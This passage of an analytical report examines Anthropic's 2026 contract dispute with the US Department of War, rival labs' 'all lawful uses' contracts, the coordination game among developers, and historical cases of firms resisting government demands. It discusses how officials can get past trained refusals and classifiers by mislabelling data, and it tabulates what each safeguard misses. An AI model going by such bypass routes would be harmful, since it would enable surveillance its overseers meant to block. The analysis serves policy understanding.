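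Mythos probably helped Anthropic more than any wording could have, because a supplier with a capability its rivals lack is more valuable to the state, even with two limits attached. Defending computer networks requires neither autonomous weapons nor mass surveillance, so Mythos let both sides cooperate without settling the dispute. The episode therefore doesn't show that the state came to accept the limits.

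### Why did the talks fail?

Anthropic's two limits explain why the department stopped wanting the contract better than they explain why it punished the company. Michael called the limits unworkable in January, and Hegseth demanded their removal in February. In April, all three D.C. Circuit judges, including Henderson, described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for its exclusion, in the order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But the department had worked under the same limits for two years, and when it tired of them it could have changed suppliers without designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

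Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the press, and the orders came the day after Amodei's public refusal. In his memorandum, Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought officials might well have made a quiet deal once they had punished the company publicly.

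But some of the timing counts against her. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's statement, and it depended on whether Anthropic signed. He did not offer to spare the company if it refused quietly. The government's lawyers insisted that the department would have seen the same risk in a silent refusal. Publicity probably made the punishment faster and broader, especially the boycott and the insults, but keeping quiet might not have prevented a designation.

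The government's explanation is that it distrusted Anthropic. The strong form of this claim, that Anthropic might secretly sabotage Claude, is hard to believe. No contract can stop a supplier from sabotaging its own software, so an official who feared this would not have been trying to sign one on 4 March, and the White House would not have been discussing Mythos in April.

A milder kind of distrust is more plausible. After the Maduro operation and the December meeting, officials may have feared that Anthropic would argue with them during a war. "All lawful uses" would remove most grounds for arguing, so officials could have had this fear and still wanted a contract. The fear would also explain why Amodei's deference didn't help. He kept assuring officials that Anthropic respected their decisions, but they remembered that an executive had asked questions about one of those decisions.

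The department's worry about precedent would explain both why it refused limits that seemed to place little burden on it and why it punished Anthropic so publicly. This explanation can be reconciled with Michael's "very close" email, even though any limit in the final contract could have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one. A state that has just punished a company in public can make a small private concession to it with less risk, because other suppliers have seen what asking for one can lead to. Vague wording such as "as appropriate" would also have made the concession harder for them to copy.

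The department may also have hardened its position because it could turn to other vendors. Hegseth mentioned them to Amodei, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. However, the department gave itself six months to remove Claude, which suggests that the replacements weren't ready to take over immediately. The prospect of an adequate substitute by August made it easier to lose Claude, but the department didn't need to punish Anthropic in order to switch.

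Several of these causes probably combined. The department wanted the same terms from every supplier, and it could replace Anthropic with rivals willing to accept them. Once both sides had made their positions public, officials had more to lose by letting the company refuse and walk away unharmed. If this account is right, Anthropic could have changed the outcome only by dropping its limits or getting other developers to hold them too. More careful wording might have reduced the punishment, but probably wouldn't have saved the contract.

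## Did rival developers keep the same limits by accepting "all lawful uses"?

On the evening that Hegseth shut Anthropic out, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", in effect the term Anthropic had refused, but said it had kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third. If OpenAI did keep those limits, Anthropic may have lost its contract over wording. Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the same term.

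### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, phoned Michael on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei, and they had an outline within a day, according to The Decoder. They were still settling details at 10 p.m. on 27 February.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines for the use of its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system.

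The published extract from the contract ties these limits to existing rules. The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It may not carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and other authorities.

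The weapons clause mainly holds the department to a rule that the department itself can rewrite. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, found no act of Congress specifically about autonomous weapons. The main rule is the department's own directive, which requires "appropriate" human judgment.

OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes can't loosen its limits. The contract extract only weakly supports this, because it gives a date for the weapons directive but for none of the surveillance laws, and "lawful" would normally mean lawful at the time of use. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman concluded in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that the answer depends on contract language OpenAI hasn't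 published.

The word "direct" also permits a lot. Shoker pointed out that OpenAI could let its model be used in an autonomous weapon as long as the model doesn't make the final decision. The model could pick out likely targets and plan a drone's route, and a simpler program could then fire. Anthropic's limit on "fully autonomous weapons" applied to the whole weapon rather than the model's part in it, so it would more clearly cover that drone.

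OpenAI runs its models for the department only in data centres, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer, and argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic considered the same arrangement and rejected it, because a drone can take instructions from a data centre just as it can from a human pilot. The arrangement does exclude weapons that must keep working after an enemy jams their radio links, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons to make a weapon autonomous.

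### The March amendment

The first version of the surveillance clause covered only "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that this left out location data, browsing histories and financial records bought from data brokers. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, told a critic that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse such data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a declassified 2022 intelligence report showing that the Pentagon already did so. OpenAI needs to know what existing law allows because it relies on that law to enforce its limits.

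After widespread criticism, Altman asked Michael to reopen the agreement. The new language, published on 2 March, bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It adds that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with commercially bought data. According to OpenAI, the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using the service.

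This looks like the guarantee the department had just refused Anthropic. According to Amodei, officials had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if it deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Either the department gave a friendlier company what it had denied Anthropic, or OpenAI's wording restricts the department less.

In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, imagined himself as an "evil" Pentagon lawyer reading the contract's limits narrowly. FISA defines "surveillance" roughly as intercepting communications, so the lawyer would argue that analysing purchased data isn't surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so he would allow a single search for everyone who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. If the model produced information about Americans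 during a search for foreigners, he could rely on the word "intentionally" to argue that this was allowed too.

Carson's political group receives some of its funding from Anthropic, but he also thought the clause would go further than current law if officials applied it in good faith. Restating the law in a contract can also help a supplier. OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a stranger's Fourth Amendment rights, as Tillipman explained, but it could claim that the government had breached its contract.

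Anthropic had asked for exceptions that would apply even when the government considered a use lawful. OpenAI's published limits mostly leave the government to decide what the law permits. The two companies' written red lines are therefore similar, but the companies don't have the same power to say when someone has crossed them.

### Google and xAI

Google agreed in late April to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks. The Next Web quotes a clause saying that the system is "not intended for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and that nobody should use it for either "without appropriate human oversight and control". A department lawyer could argue that the last phrase applies to surveillance too, so that mass surveillance is acceptable if a person oversees it. "Not intended for" is also weak, because it can describe a product's purpose without binding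 the buyer to anything.

According to Tom's Hardware, the contract also requires Google to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and gives Google no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

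Google avoided one kind of weapon by withdrawing from the work. After an internal ethics review, it dropped out of a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Because it didn't build the product, it wouldn't have to monitor how a customer used it.

Much less is known about xAI's terms. xAI accepted "all lawful uses" on classified systems on 23 February, the day before Hegseth threatened Amodei. Altman, a competitor, told his staff he assumed that xAI would effectively promise the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

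### The contracts The Intercept obtained

The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes an amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February. The amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. The government blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight".

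That section might give OpenAI all the control it claims to have, or very little. The papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that the two companies lack one, because the government hadn't yet released their contracts for classified networks.

Another document in the release contains a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the phrase appears in a contract version numbered P00003. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version with that number. OpenAI replied that The Intercept had received an early draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the final contract doesn't include it.

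The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. So it isn't clear what OpenAI signed, but OpenAI has confirmed that the department asked for the phrase. The request fits Hegseth's January memorandum, in which he told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

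### Was it "safety theater"?

OpenAI relies more on what it calls a safety stack than on its contract. The stack includes training that makes a model refuse some requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that check how people use the model. In his leaked memo, Amodei estimated that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He wrote that a model cannot determine whether a human will approve a strike or whether the records it is processing belong to Americans. An official can often get past a refusal by misdescribing the data. Amodei later apologised for the memo's tone (Fortune, 2026).

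OpenAI had set out its case on 28 February, before the memo leaked. It claimed its agreement had stronger guarantees than any earlier classified one because it kept "full discretion" over the safety stack, ran the models itself and had security-cleared engineers working alongside officials. It said other labs had instead weakened their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies.

The contrast seems unfair to Anthropic. According to thezvi's post, the version of Claude for classified networks already had trained refusals and classifiers, and Anthropic's engineers helped run it. But this also weakens Amodei's criticism, since Anthropic used many of the safeguards he was disparaging. The main difference was that Anthropic also wanted explicit limits in the contract.

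Those limits matter when a safeguard blocks something lawful. If the contract forbids the use, the safeguard enforces the contract, but if the contract allows all lawful purposes, the department can argue that the safeguard breaches it. Tillipman asked which provision would then prevail, and the published text doesn't settle the question. If OpenAI's discretion prevails, the company has more practical control than Anthropic asked for, because it can change its classifiers without the government's consent. If "all lawful purposes" prevails, OpenAI's limits add little to existing law.

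Altman told OpenAI staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions," and hoped that having the best models would persuade the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". This suggests that OpenAI may be able to keep its safety stack only while its models are better than those of less restrictive rivals.

### How would anyone notice a breach?

When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. On a classified network, a supplier may see neither the requests nor the answers. Each way of enforcing a limit would then detect different things:

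| Safeguard | What it could detect | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Nothing by themselves | Any breach the supplier never hears about |
| Trained refusals | Openly forbidden requests | Requests with a false description |
| Classifiers | Suspicious patterns across many requests | Forbidden work that looks routine |
| Cleared engineers | Misuse in projects they work on | Projects that officials keep from them |
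| Audits | Past misuse that left a record | Unrecorded use, and any use until the next audit |
| Courts | Misuse that someone can prove | Secret use with no known victim |

Trained refusals work even when the supplier can't see how the model is being used. But if an analyst uploads the travel records of 10,000 people in Ohio and labels them as foreign, the model may have no way to check the label.

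A classifier can do better by counting requests, since one summary of a person's movements may be routine but a million are not. It will also raise many false alarms. If officials make a million requests a day and 100 are forbidden, a classifier that catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 90 forbidden requests and about 10,000 permitted ones. Ten security-cleared engineers who can each check 200 a day would find about 18 of the 90. The supplier could block every flagged request automatically, but that would obstruct thousands of legitimate tasks a day.

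Engineers with security clearance can identify a project's purpose better than a classifier can. But secrecy rules may prevent them from telling their own chief executive what they saw, and the engineers depend on officials for access. Audits would help, especially if an independent inspector with clearance could read system records that the department couldn't alter. The published extracts give nobody that right, although the redacted oversight section might.

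Even a supplier that discovers a breach may have no quick way to stop it. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that these deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible contracts outside the main procurement rules, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. Under an ordinary contract, it would usually have to keep working and seek money later. It could cancel if the contract allows, but the misuse would have happened by then. The government may also refuse to give up the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used its powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

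Many deals also involve an intermediary, such as Palantir. The rules a soldier works under may then come from the intermediary's contract, which could have weaker limits than the developer's agreement with the government.

People whose records the model analysed could go to court, but they would first have to find out about the analysis. According to Astral Codex Ten, courts have broadly declined to let people challenge the government's claim that the President has inherent power to authorise foreign intelligence surveillance.

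### Would it help if every developer held the same limits?

In the ten-demand example with a precedent cost, the state refused a deal with two limits because the deal was worth 65 to it and a rival was worth 70. If every rival had held the same limits, the alternative would have fallen to 50 and the state would have accepted the deal.

The strategy can work even if some developers don't keep the limits. Suppose xAI accepts all lawful uses, but its model is less useful, so buying from it is worth only 60 to the state. The state still does better by accepting the two limits, which is worth 65 to it. A developer that drops the limits matters only if its model is good enough, so if OpenAI's and Google's models were more useful to the military than xAI's, their decisions to sign hurt Anthropic more.

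Whether rivals would join depends partly on how much they object to the disputed uses. The developer in the earlier example lost 60 from each, so without a penalty it would refuse whatever its rivals did. Now imagine two developers that would lose only 10 from each. If both hold the limits, each gets a deal worth 34. If both sign everything, each gets 14. If only one signs, it also takes over the other's government business. The table shows one developer's payoff:

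| Developer's choice | Rival holds | Rival signs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold both limits | 34 | 0 |
| Sign, if the rival's business is worth 30 | 44 | 14 |
| Sign, if the rival's business is worth 10 | 24 | 14 |

If the rival's business is worth 30, each developer does better by signing, whatever the other does. Both therefore sign and get 14, although each would get 34 if both held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold won't help unless something enforces it.

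If the rival's business is worth only 10, each developer does best by copying the other. This is an assurance game, in which both would hold if each trusted the other to. In this example, a developer should hold if it thinks its rival is more than about 58% likely to hold. That threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. If there are three, each with an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is only 51%, so the developer should sign if one defector would be enough to replace it.

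A state can make developers more likely to give up their limits by punishing any developer that keeps them alone. In the assurance game, a penalty of 100 means a developer must be about 92% sure that its rival will also keep its limits, instead of 58%. Banning one supplier across the whole government also gives its rivals more business to take over, which can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. After Trump's order, the State Department and other agencies began switching from Claude to OpenAI.

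The events of February are consistent with either game. On 26 February, Altman told staff that the dispute was "an issue for the whole industry" and that OpenAI shared Anthropic's main red lines, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He had phoned Michael the day before. Amodei accused him of undercutting public support for Anthropic and so making the company easier to punish. OpenAI said it was trying to calm the dispute. It also asked the department to offer every lab the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk.

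Altman may have been sincere and still weakened Anthropic's position. In an assurance game, a developer signs if it expects others to sign, and Altman expected xAI to sign. But a rival that takes over a banned supplier's work may itself need allies later, when the state asks it to drop one of its own limits.

### Letters, antitrust and Congress

Townhall reported that almost 500 people at OpenAI and Google signed the letter supporting Anthropic. Tillipman thought the letter and a user boycott, which helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store, had led to OpenAI's March amendment. Employees of both companies also supported Anthropic in court, though this didn't commit their employers to anything.

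Google's staff had less success. More than 580 signed a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse the classified deal, but the company confirmed it the next day. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with 2018, when several employees resigned over Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract.

The companies could coordinate better than their employees, but antitrust law limits agreements between competitors about the terms they will offer customers. According to thezvi's post, OpenAI believed that the law prevented it from consulting Anthropic, so the two never compared the terms the department was offering them. Each could still publish its limits independently and say it would keep them if others did, although even public signals can carry legal risk if they amount to an agreement. The department also planned a working group with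 the leading labs, but the labs can't easily agree on what to refuse the department in meetings that it runs.

Developers generally have more freedom to lobby together for a law. A statute that banned a use would bind every supplier, so none could win business by allowing it. It would also change what "lawful" means in all the contracts, including xAI's, and nobody could object that a private company was dictating to the military. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" to give people time to think before an AI weapon strikes. Five seconds may not be enough to check a target, but an inspector could verify that an operator had that much time.

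At the end of April, Axios described Congress as far from passing limits on military AI, though supporters hoped to add some to the annual defence bill. A statute would still need inspectors and a way to enforce it on classified networks. Government rules can also undermine the limits developers set themselves. In early 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys technology for civilian agencies, proposed a contract clause that would require AI suppliers to allow any lawful government purpose and forbid their systems from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies.

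## How have other firms and institutions fared with narrow limits?

The deals that AI developers signed in 2026 are too recent to show whether their limits will last. Other companies, and some law firms and universities, have held limits against governments for longer, and several of their disputes looked quite different a few years after they seemed to be over.

### One phone in California

In December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The FBI had Farook's iPhone but not the passcode, and in February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the bureau break in, as The Intercept (2016) reported.

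Apple wrote in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) that it had handed over the data it held and made its engineers available to advise the FBI. But it refused to write a new version of the iPhone's operating system that lacked several security features. That version would have let a computer try millions of passcodes.

The letter praised the FBI's professionals and their intentions. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, asked the government to withdraw its demand and take the debate to Congress (Zillman, 2016), so he accepted that elected officials could settle the question. The FBI described the tool it wanted as one for a single phone, but Apple called it a backdoor that anyone who obtained it could use on other phones.

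Apple's limit was unusually easy to monitor because Apple itself would have had to break it. Anthropic had already delivered Claude, so it had to find out how officials were using it.

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. Apple argued that if the Act covered this demand, officials could next make the company write software to intercept messages. Two weeks after the California order, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn denied the government a similar order in a drug case, so Apple had a reasonable chance of winning.

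No higher court decided the question. The day before a hearing in March, the government said that an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped the case. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not asked one of its specialist units for help until days before going to court, although that unit knew of a vendor that had nearly solved the problem. The inspector general also found that one FBI official was unhappy that the vendor's success ended the case against Apple. At least some officials seem to have wanted a legal precedent as well as access to the phone.

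Attorney General William Barr renewed the demand in 2020, publicly pressing Apple to help unlock two phones that belonged to a gunman in Pensacola, Florida. Apple again gave investigators data but no new software, and the FBI again got into the phones without it.

But Apple may have given way on a related issue, the encryption of iCloud backups. Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple had dropped a plan to encrypt the backups so that even Apple couldn't read them. It did so after the FBI objected, though Reuters could not establish why. A backup holds much of what is on a phone, and Apple could give it to anyone with a warrant, so for many users Apple's refusal to unlock phones protected less than it appeared to.

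### The same company in Britain

Apple introduced that stronger encryption, called Advanced Data Protection, in December 2022. In early 2025, the British government secretly gave Apple a "technical capability notice", an order under a 2016 law that requires a company to keep the ability to help investigators. Apple had long said it would never build a backdoor, and in February 2025 it withdrew the feature in Britain instead of building one. Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026) describes the withdrawal as a restriction on new users.

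Martin (2026) wrote in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have "effectively complied". Apple kept its promise never to build a backdoor, but it stopped offering British users the stronger encryption for their backups. It therefore holds the keys to those backups and can decrypt them when it receives a lawful request, which leaves users no safer than if it had broken its promise.

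Users outside the UK did better. They could still turn on the feature on 21 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), so giving up one market may have been a good trade for them.

Apple also had the US government's support for a while. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data. In October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September covering only British users. This gave American officials less reason to object, and two British officials told the newspaper that the Trump administration was no longer pressing them to rescind the order.

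Secrecy made it hard for Apple to rally anyone else. A company can't easily use public opinion to make its refusal credible if the public isn't allowed to know what it refused. The government argued at first that even the existence of Apple's legal challenge must stay secret, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, rejected that argument in April 2025. Two members of the US Congress later told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the Vice President and the Attorney General but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

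The case is still open. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after a change of circumstances, and Apple began a second in July 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). On 19 November those three judges ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm the notice, but they did not decide whether the notice was lawful. The main hearing should take place in the first half of 2027. The government replied that decisions about public safety must be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies", which is close to what the Pentagon told Anthropic.

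### Google accepts censorship and then leaves

Google opened a Chinese search engine, google.cn, in January 2006 and agreed to remove results that the government banned. It set two limits. It would tell users whenever it had removed something, and it would keep Gmail and its blogging service off servers in China to make it harder for officials to obtain users' messages. Anyone could check the first limit, because the notice appeared on the results page.

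Google kept both limits for four years while the government asked for more. In 2009, China blocked YouTube and made Google suspend parts of its Chinese search service, officially because of pornography.

In January 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems and tried to reach the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It did not directly accuse the government. If officials were behind the attack, they had found a way to get users' messages without asking Google to give up its limit. Google said it would stop censoring search results, and in March it began sending mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

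China had a good alternative in Baidu, a domestic search engine with more than half the market. Google had about a third of the market but earned only a small part of its worldwide revenue in China. Neither side badly needed the other, and no court was likely to protect Google, so a break was easier than a compromise.

By 2014 China had blocked almost all of Google's services. The company had stopped taking part in censorship, but people in China had lost a search engine that notified them when it censored results. In 2018, The Intercept revealed that Google was developing another censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. After staff protested, Google said in 2019 that it had ended the project.

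### A pledge that lasted less than seven years

Google adopted its 2018 limit on weapons under pressure from its own staff. No state was threatening the company, so the case is mainly evidence of how long a voluntary limit lasts.

After employees protested against Project Maven, Google published AI principles in June 2018. It promised not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violates international norms. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. In October, it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles.

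Google's staff kept the company out of further work on Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the project's software in 2024, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion the following year.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. The following year, Google signed its classified agreement with the Department of War.

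In 2020, the pledge would have looked like a success, since it was public and had already led Google to give up a chance at a very large contract. But Google could change it without anyone else's agreement. The threat from employees had also weakened. In 2024, Google fired about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with Israel.

### An offer that came too late

Lavabit was a small encrypted email service in Texas, run by its founder, Ladar Levison. In June 2013, the FBI obtained an order for technical data about one user's messages, such as who was writing to whom, but not what the messages said. The user was widely reported to be Edward Snowden, who had leaked National Security Agency secrets.

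Levison first told agents that he would not comply, although he had given data to investigators in earlier cases. Two weeks later, with a court hearing approaching, he offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days. For another $1,500, he would deliver it more often. Prosecutors rejected the offer because they wanted the data in real time and would have had to trust Levison to collect it.

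By then they were also demanding Lavabit's encryption keys, which could have exposed the traffic of all its roughly 400,000 users. Levison handed over the keys on paper, in type too small to be practical. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied them electronically. He gave in after two days, and closed Lavabit the next day so that the FBI could not use the keys to watch his customers.

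Levison eventually proposed a sensible limit, offering to provide one user's data and nobody else's. Prosecutors might have accepted some version of it if he had offered it on the first day, because they were then asking for data on only one account. But he offered it after refusing everything, and by then they had little reason to rely on his cooperation.

The delay also hurt Levison in court. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Richmond upheld the penalty without deciding whether the government could demand the keys, because he had not properly raised his main arguments before the trial judge. He had represented himself at an early hearing. A large AI developer would have better lawyers, but it could make a similar mistake if it negotiated for weeks without putting its legal objections in writing. Levison reopened Lavabit in 2017 with a new design.

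### Law firms that settled and law firms that sued

In spring 2025, President Trump signed executive orders against several law firms that had represented his opponents or taken up causes he disliked. The orders threatened to revoke lawyers' security clearances, keep them out of federal buildings and cancel their clients' government contracts.

Paul Weiss, a New York firm under one of these orders, made a deal, and Trump withdrew the order. Eight more firms then settled to avoid orders of their own. Together, the nine pledged $940 million in free legal work, according to The Global Legal Post's *‘Uniquely harmful’: Judge overturns executive order against Jenner & Block*. The pledges were large but affordable. Kirkland & Ellis, for example, promised $125 million, about 1.4% of what it earned in 2024 alone.

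Several of the firms said they would still choose their own clients and cases, but it is hard to tell whether they kept this limit. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026), a scathing article about the firms, cites the legal journalist David Lat's finding that big firms are mostly missing from the many lawsuits against the administration's policies. A partner who turns down such a case may be afraid or just too busy, and the firm can say it made its own choice either way. Trump's personal lawyer, Boris Epshteyn, who had negotiated the deals, reportedly also tried to get firms to help with trade agreements, though Masnick wrote that it was unclear whether he succeeded.

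Settling had other drawbacks. Four prominent litigators left Paul Weiss to start their own firm, and Microsoft moved a case from a firm that had settled to one that was suing. Still, Lat thought in mid-2026 that the firms that made deals had not fared so badly.

A few weeks later, the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine firms. The American Bar Association had sued the White House over the orders and was demanding Epshteyn's communications. The department responded by demanding much the same information from the firms. It also wanted their chairs or managing partners to testify, according to Law360's *DOJ Unveils Law Firm Subpoenas In ABA Docs Bid Fight*. Masnick quotes a New York Times report that some firms feared a new executive order if they resisted.

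The subpoenas also went to the four firms that had sued, according to LawFuel's *Trump DOJ Subpoenas 14 Big Law Firms in ABA Fight* (2026), so they don't prove that settling invites further demands. But a firm that settled to avoid a fight had more to lose by starting one now. It may also face demands from Democrats. In November 2026, Congressman Jamie Raskin said that the firms that settled could expect subpoenas from the House Judiciary Committee in 2027, according to Political Wire's *Subpoenas Coming for Law Firms Who Capitulated to Trump* (2026).

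Whether settling is cheaper than fighting depends on how likely the state is to repeat its threat. Suppose paying off a threat costs a firm 40, while fighting costs 100 and ends the matter. If the chance of a repeat after each payment is 30%, settling costs about 57 on average, so it is cheaper. If the chance is above 60%, fighting is cheaper. Settling may raise the chance by showing that the firm will pay.

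The four firms that fought the orders were Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Perkins Coie sued on 11 March 2025 and won on 2 May, and the others had won by the end of June. In *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that every court to consider one of these orders had found grave constitutional violations and permanently blocked it. The Miami Herald reported that presidents of both parties had appointed the judges.

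Fighting the executive orders did not fully settle the dispute. On 2 March 2026, the Justice Department said it would drop its appeals, then changed its mind. The Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reports that the court let it continue. The D.C. Circuit heard the case on 14 May. The firms could operate normally in the meantime, but they still had to pay for the appeal and risked losing it.

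Their victories are better evidence for suing than for narrow red lines. They refused everything the President wanted, rather than conceding most of it and holding out on one point, and the judges saw his actions against them as punishment for lawful speech and association. A developer in a contract dispute has a weaker claim, as Anthropic found in the D.C. Circuit.

### Columbia and Harvard

Columbia University came closer to following this strategy. In March 2025, the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million of the university's grants and contracts, accusing it of failing to protect Jewish students, and sent a list of demands. Two weeks later, Columbia accepted most of them. It restricted masks at protests, gave 36 campus officers the power to arrest people, and appointed a senior official to review its Middle East programmes. It did not accept the government's demand for full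 outside control of its department of Middle Eastern, South Asian and African studies.

The government did not restore the money. Health officials froze more research funding, and the pressure continued until the two sides signed an agreement in July. Columbia promised to pay $200 million over three years, plus $21 million to settle claims of discrimination against Jewish employees. It also accepted an independent monitor and agreed to hand over admissions data. In return, it got most of its grants back.

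Columbia's leaders said that they had protected the university's independence. Under one clause, nothing in the agreement gives the government authority to dictate hiring, admissions or academic speech. Officials clearly can't pick a professor under this clause, but it leaves room for a great deal of influence short of dictating. A university may change its admissions without being ordered to if it must report on them to a government that recently cut off its funds.

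Columbia's experience also supports the advice to concede as part of a package. Its concessions in March were mostly one-sided, and the government kept the money. The government returned it in July under a deal in which each side's promises depended on the other's.

Harvard received a more intrusive list of demands in April 2025, including outside audits of the range of opinion among its students and staff. It refused, and within hours the government froze $2.2 billion in grants. Harvard sued, and on 3 September Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Harvard for its speech.

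But litigation didn't stop new demands either. The administration opened further investigations and tried to bar Harvard from enrolling foreign students, which the courts blocked. In December, it appealed against Burroughs's ruling. Early in 2026, after months of reports about a possible $500 million deal, Trump said he wanted $1 billion from the university.

Harvard had already made some concessions, changing its definition of antisemitism and replacing the leaders of its Middle East centre. It could also better afford a fight, with an endowment of over $50 billion compared with Columbia's roughly $15 billion. And it had seen how little Columbia gained from its first concessions, while Columbia, which faced the government first, had no example to learn from.

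### What a handful of cases can show

People remember these cases because they were dramatic. A government that quietly accepts a supplier's limit rarely makes the news. Suppose 100 suppliers each hold a limit, and the government accepts 80 of them and fights 20. If newspapers report every fight but only four of the quiet agreements, a reader will know of 24 cases and think governments fight 83% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

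Anthropic's limits were one of these quiet successes for two years. The department had accepted them, but most people learned this only when it stopped accepting them.

Some failures also get little publicity. Apple is famous for refusing to unlock Farook's phone, but fewer people remember that in 2018 it moved Chinese users' iCloud data, and the encryption keys for it, to China to comply with local law. Some suppliers have surely dropped a limit after slight private pressure and never disclosed it. We don't know whether such failures are more common than unpublicized successes, so we can't tell whether the public record makes the strategy look better or worse than it is.

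Legal secrecy also keeps some cases from the public. Levison could not tell his customers why he was closing Lavabit, and the British government refused for almost two years to confirm its notice to Apple. Other companies may have received similar notices and obeyed them, or persuaded officials to withdraw them. Others will probably find it just as hard to learn from the history of a developer that works on classified systems.

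The firms that settled are also hard to compare with those that sued, because a firm is more likely to sue if it has a strong case and clients who will stay. Many of the firms that settled earned most of their money from corporate deals, where clients want lawyers who are on good terms with regulators. If these firms had sued, they might have won in court and still lost more business than Perkins Coie did.

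The rulings that four firms won probably made it harder for the President to make new threats against the nine that settled, and may partly explain the relative peace those nine have had. If all 13 had settled, each might have faced new demands sooner. The four firms, in turn, cited Paul Weiss's deal on appeal as evidence of how dangerous the orders were, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders*.

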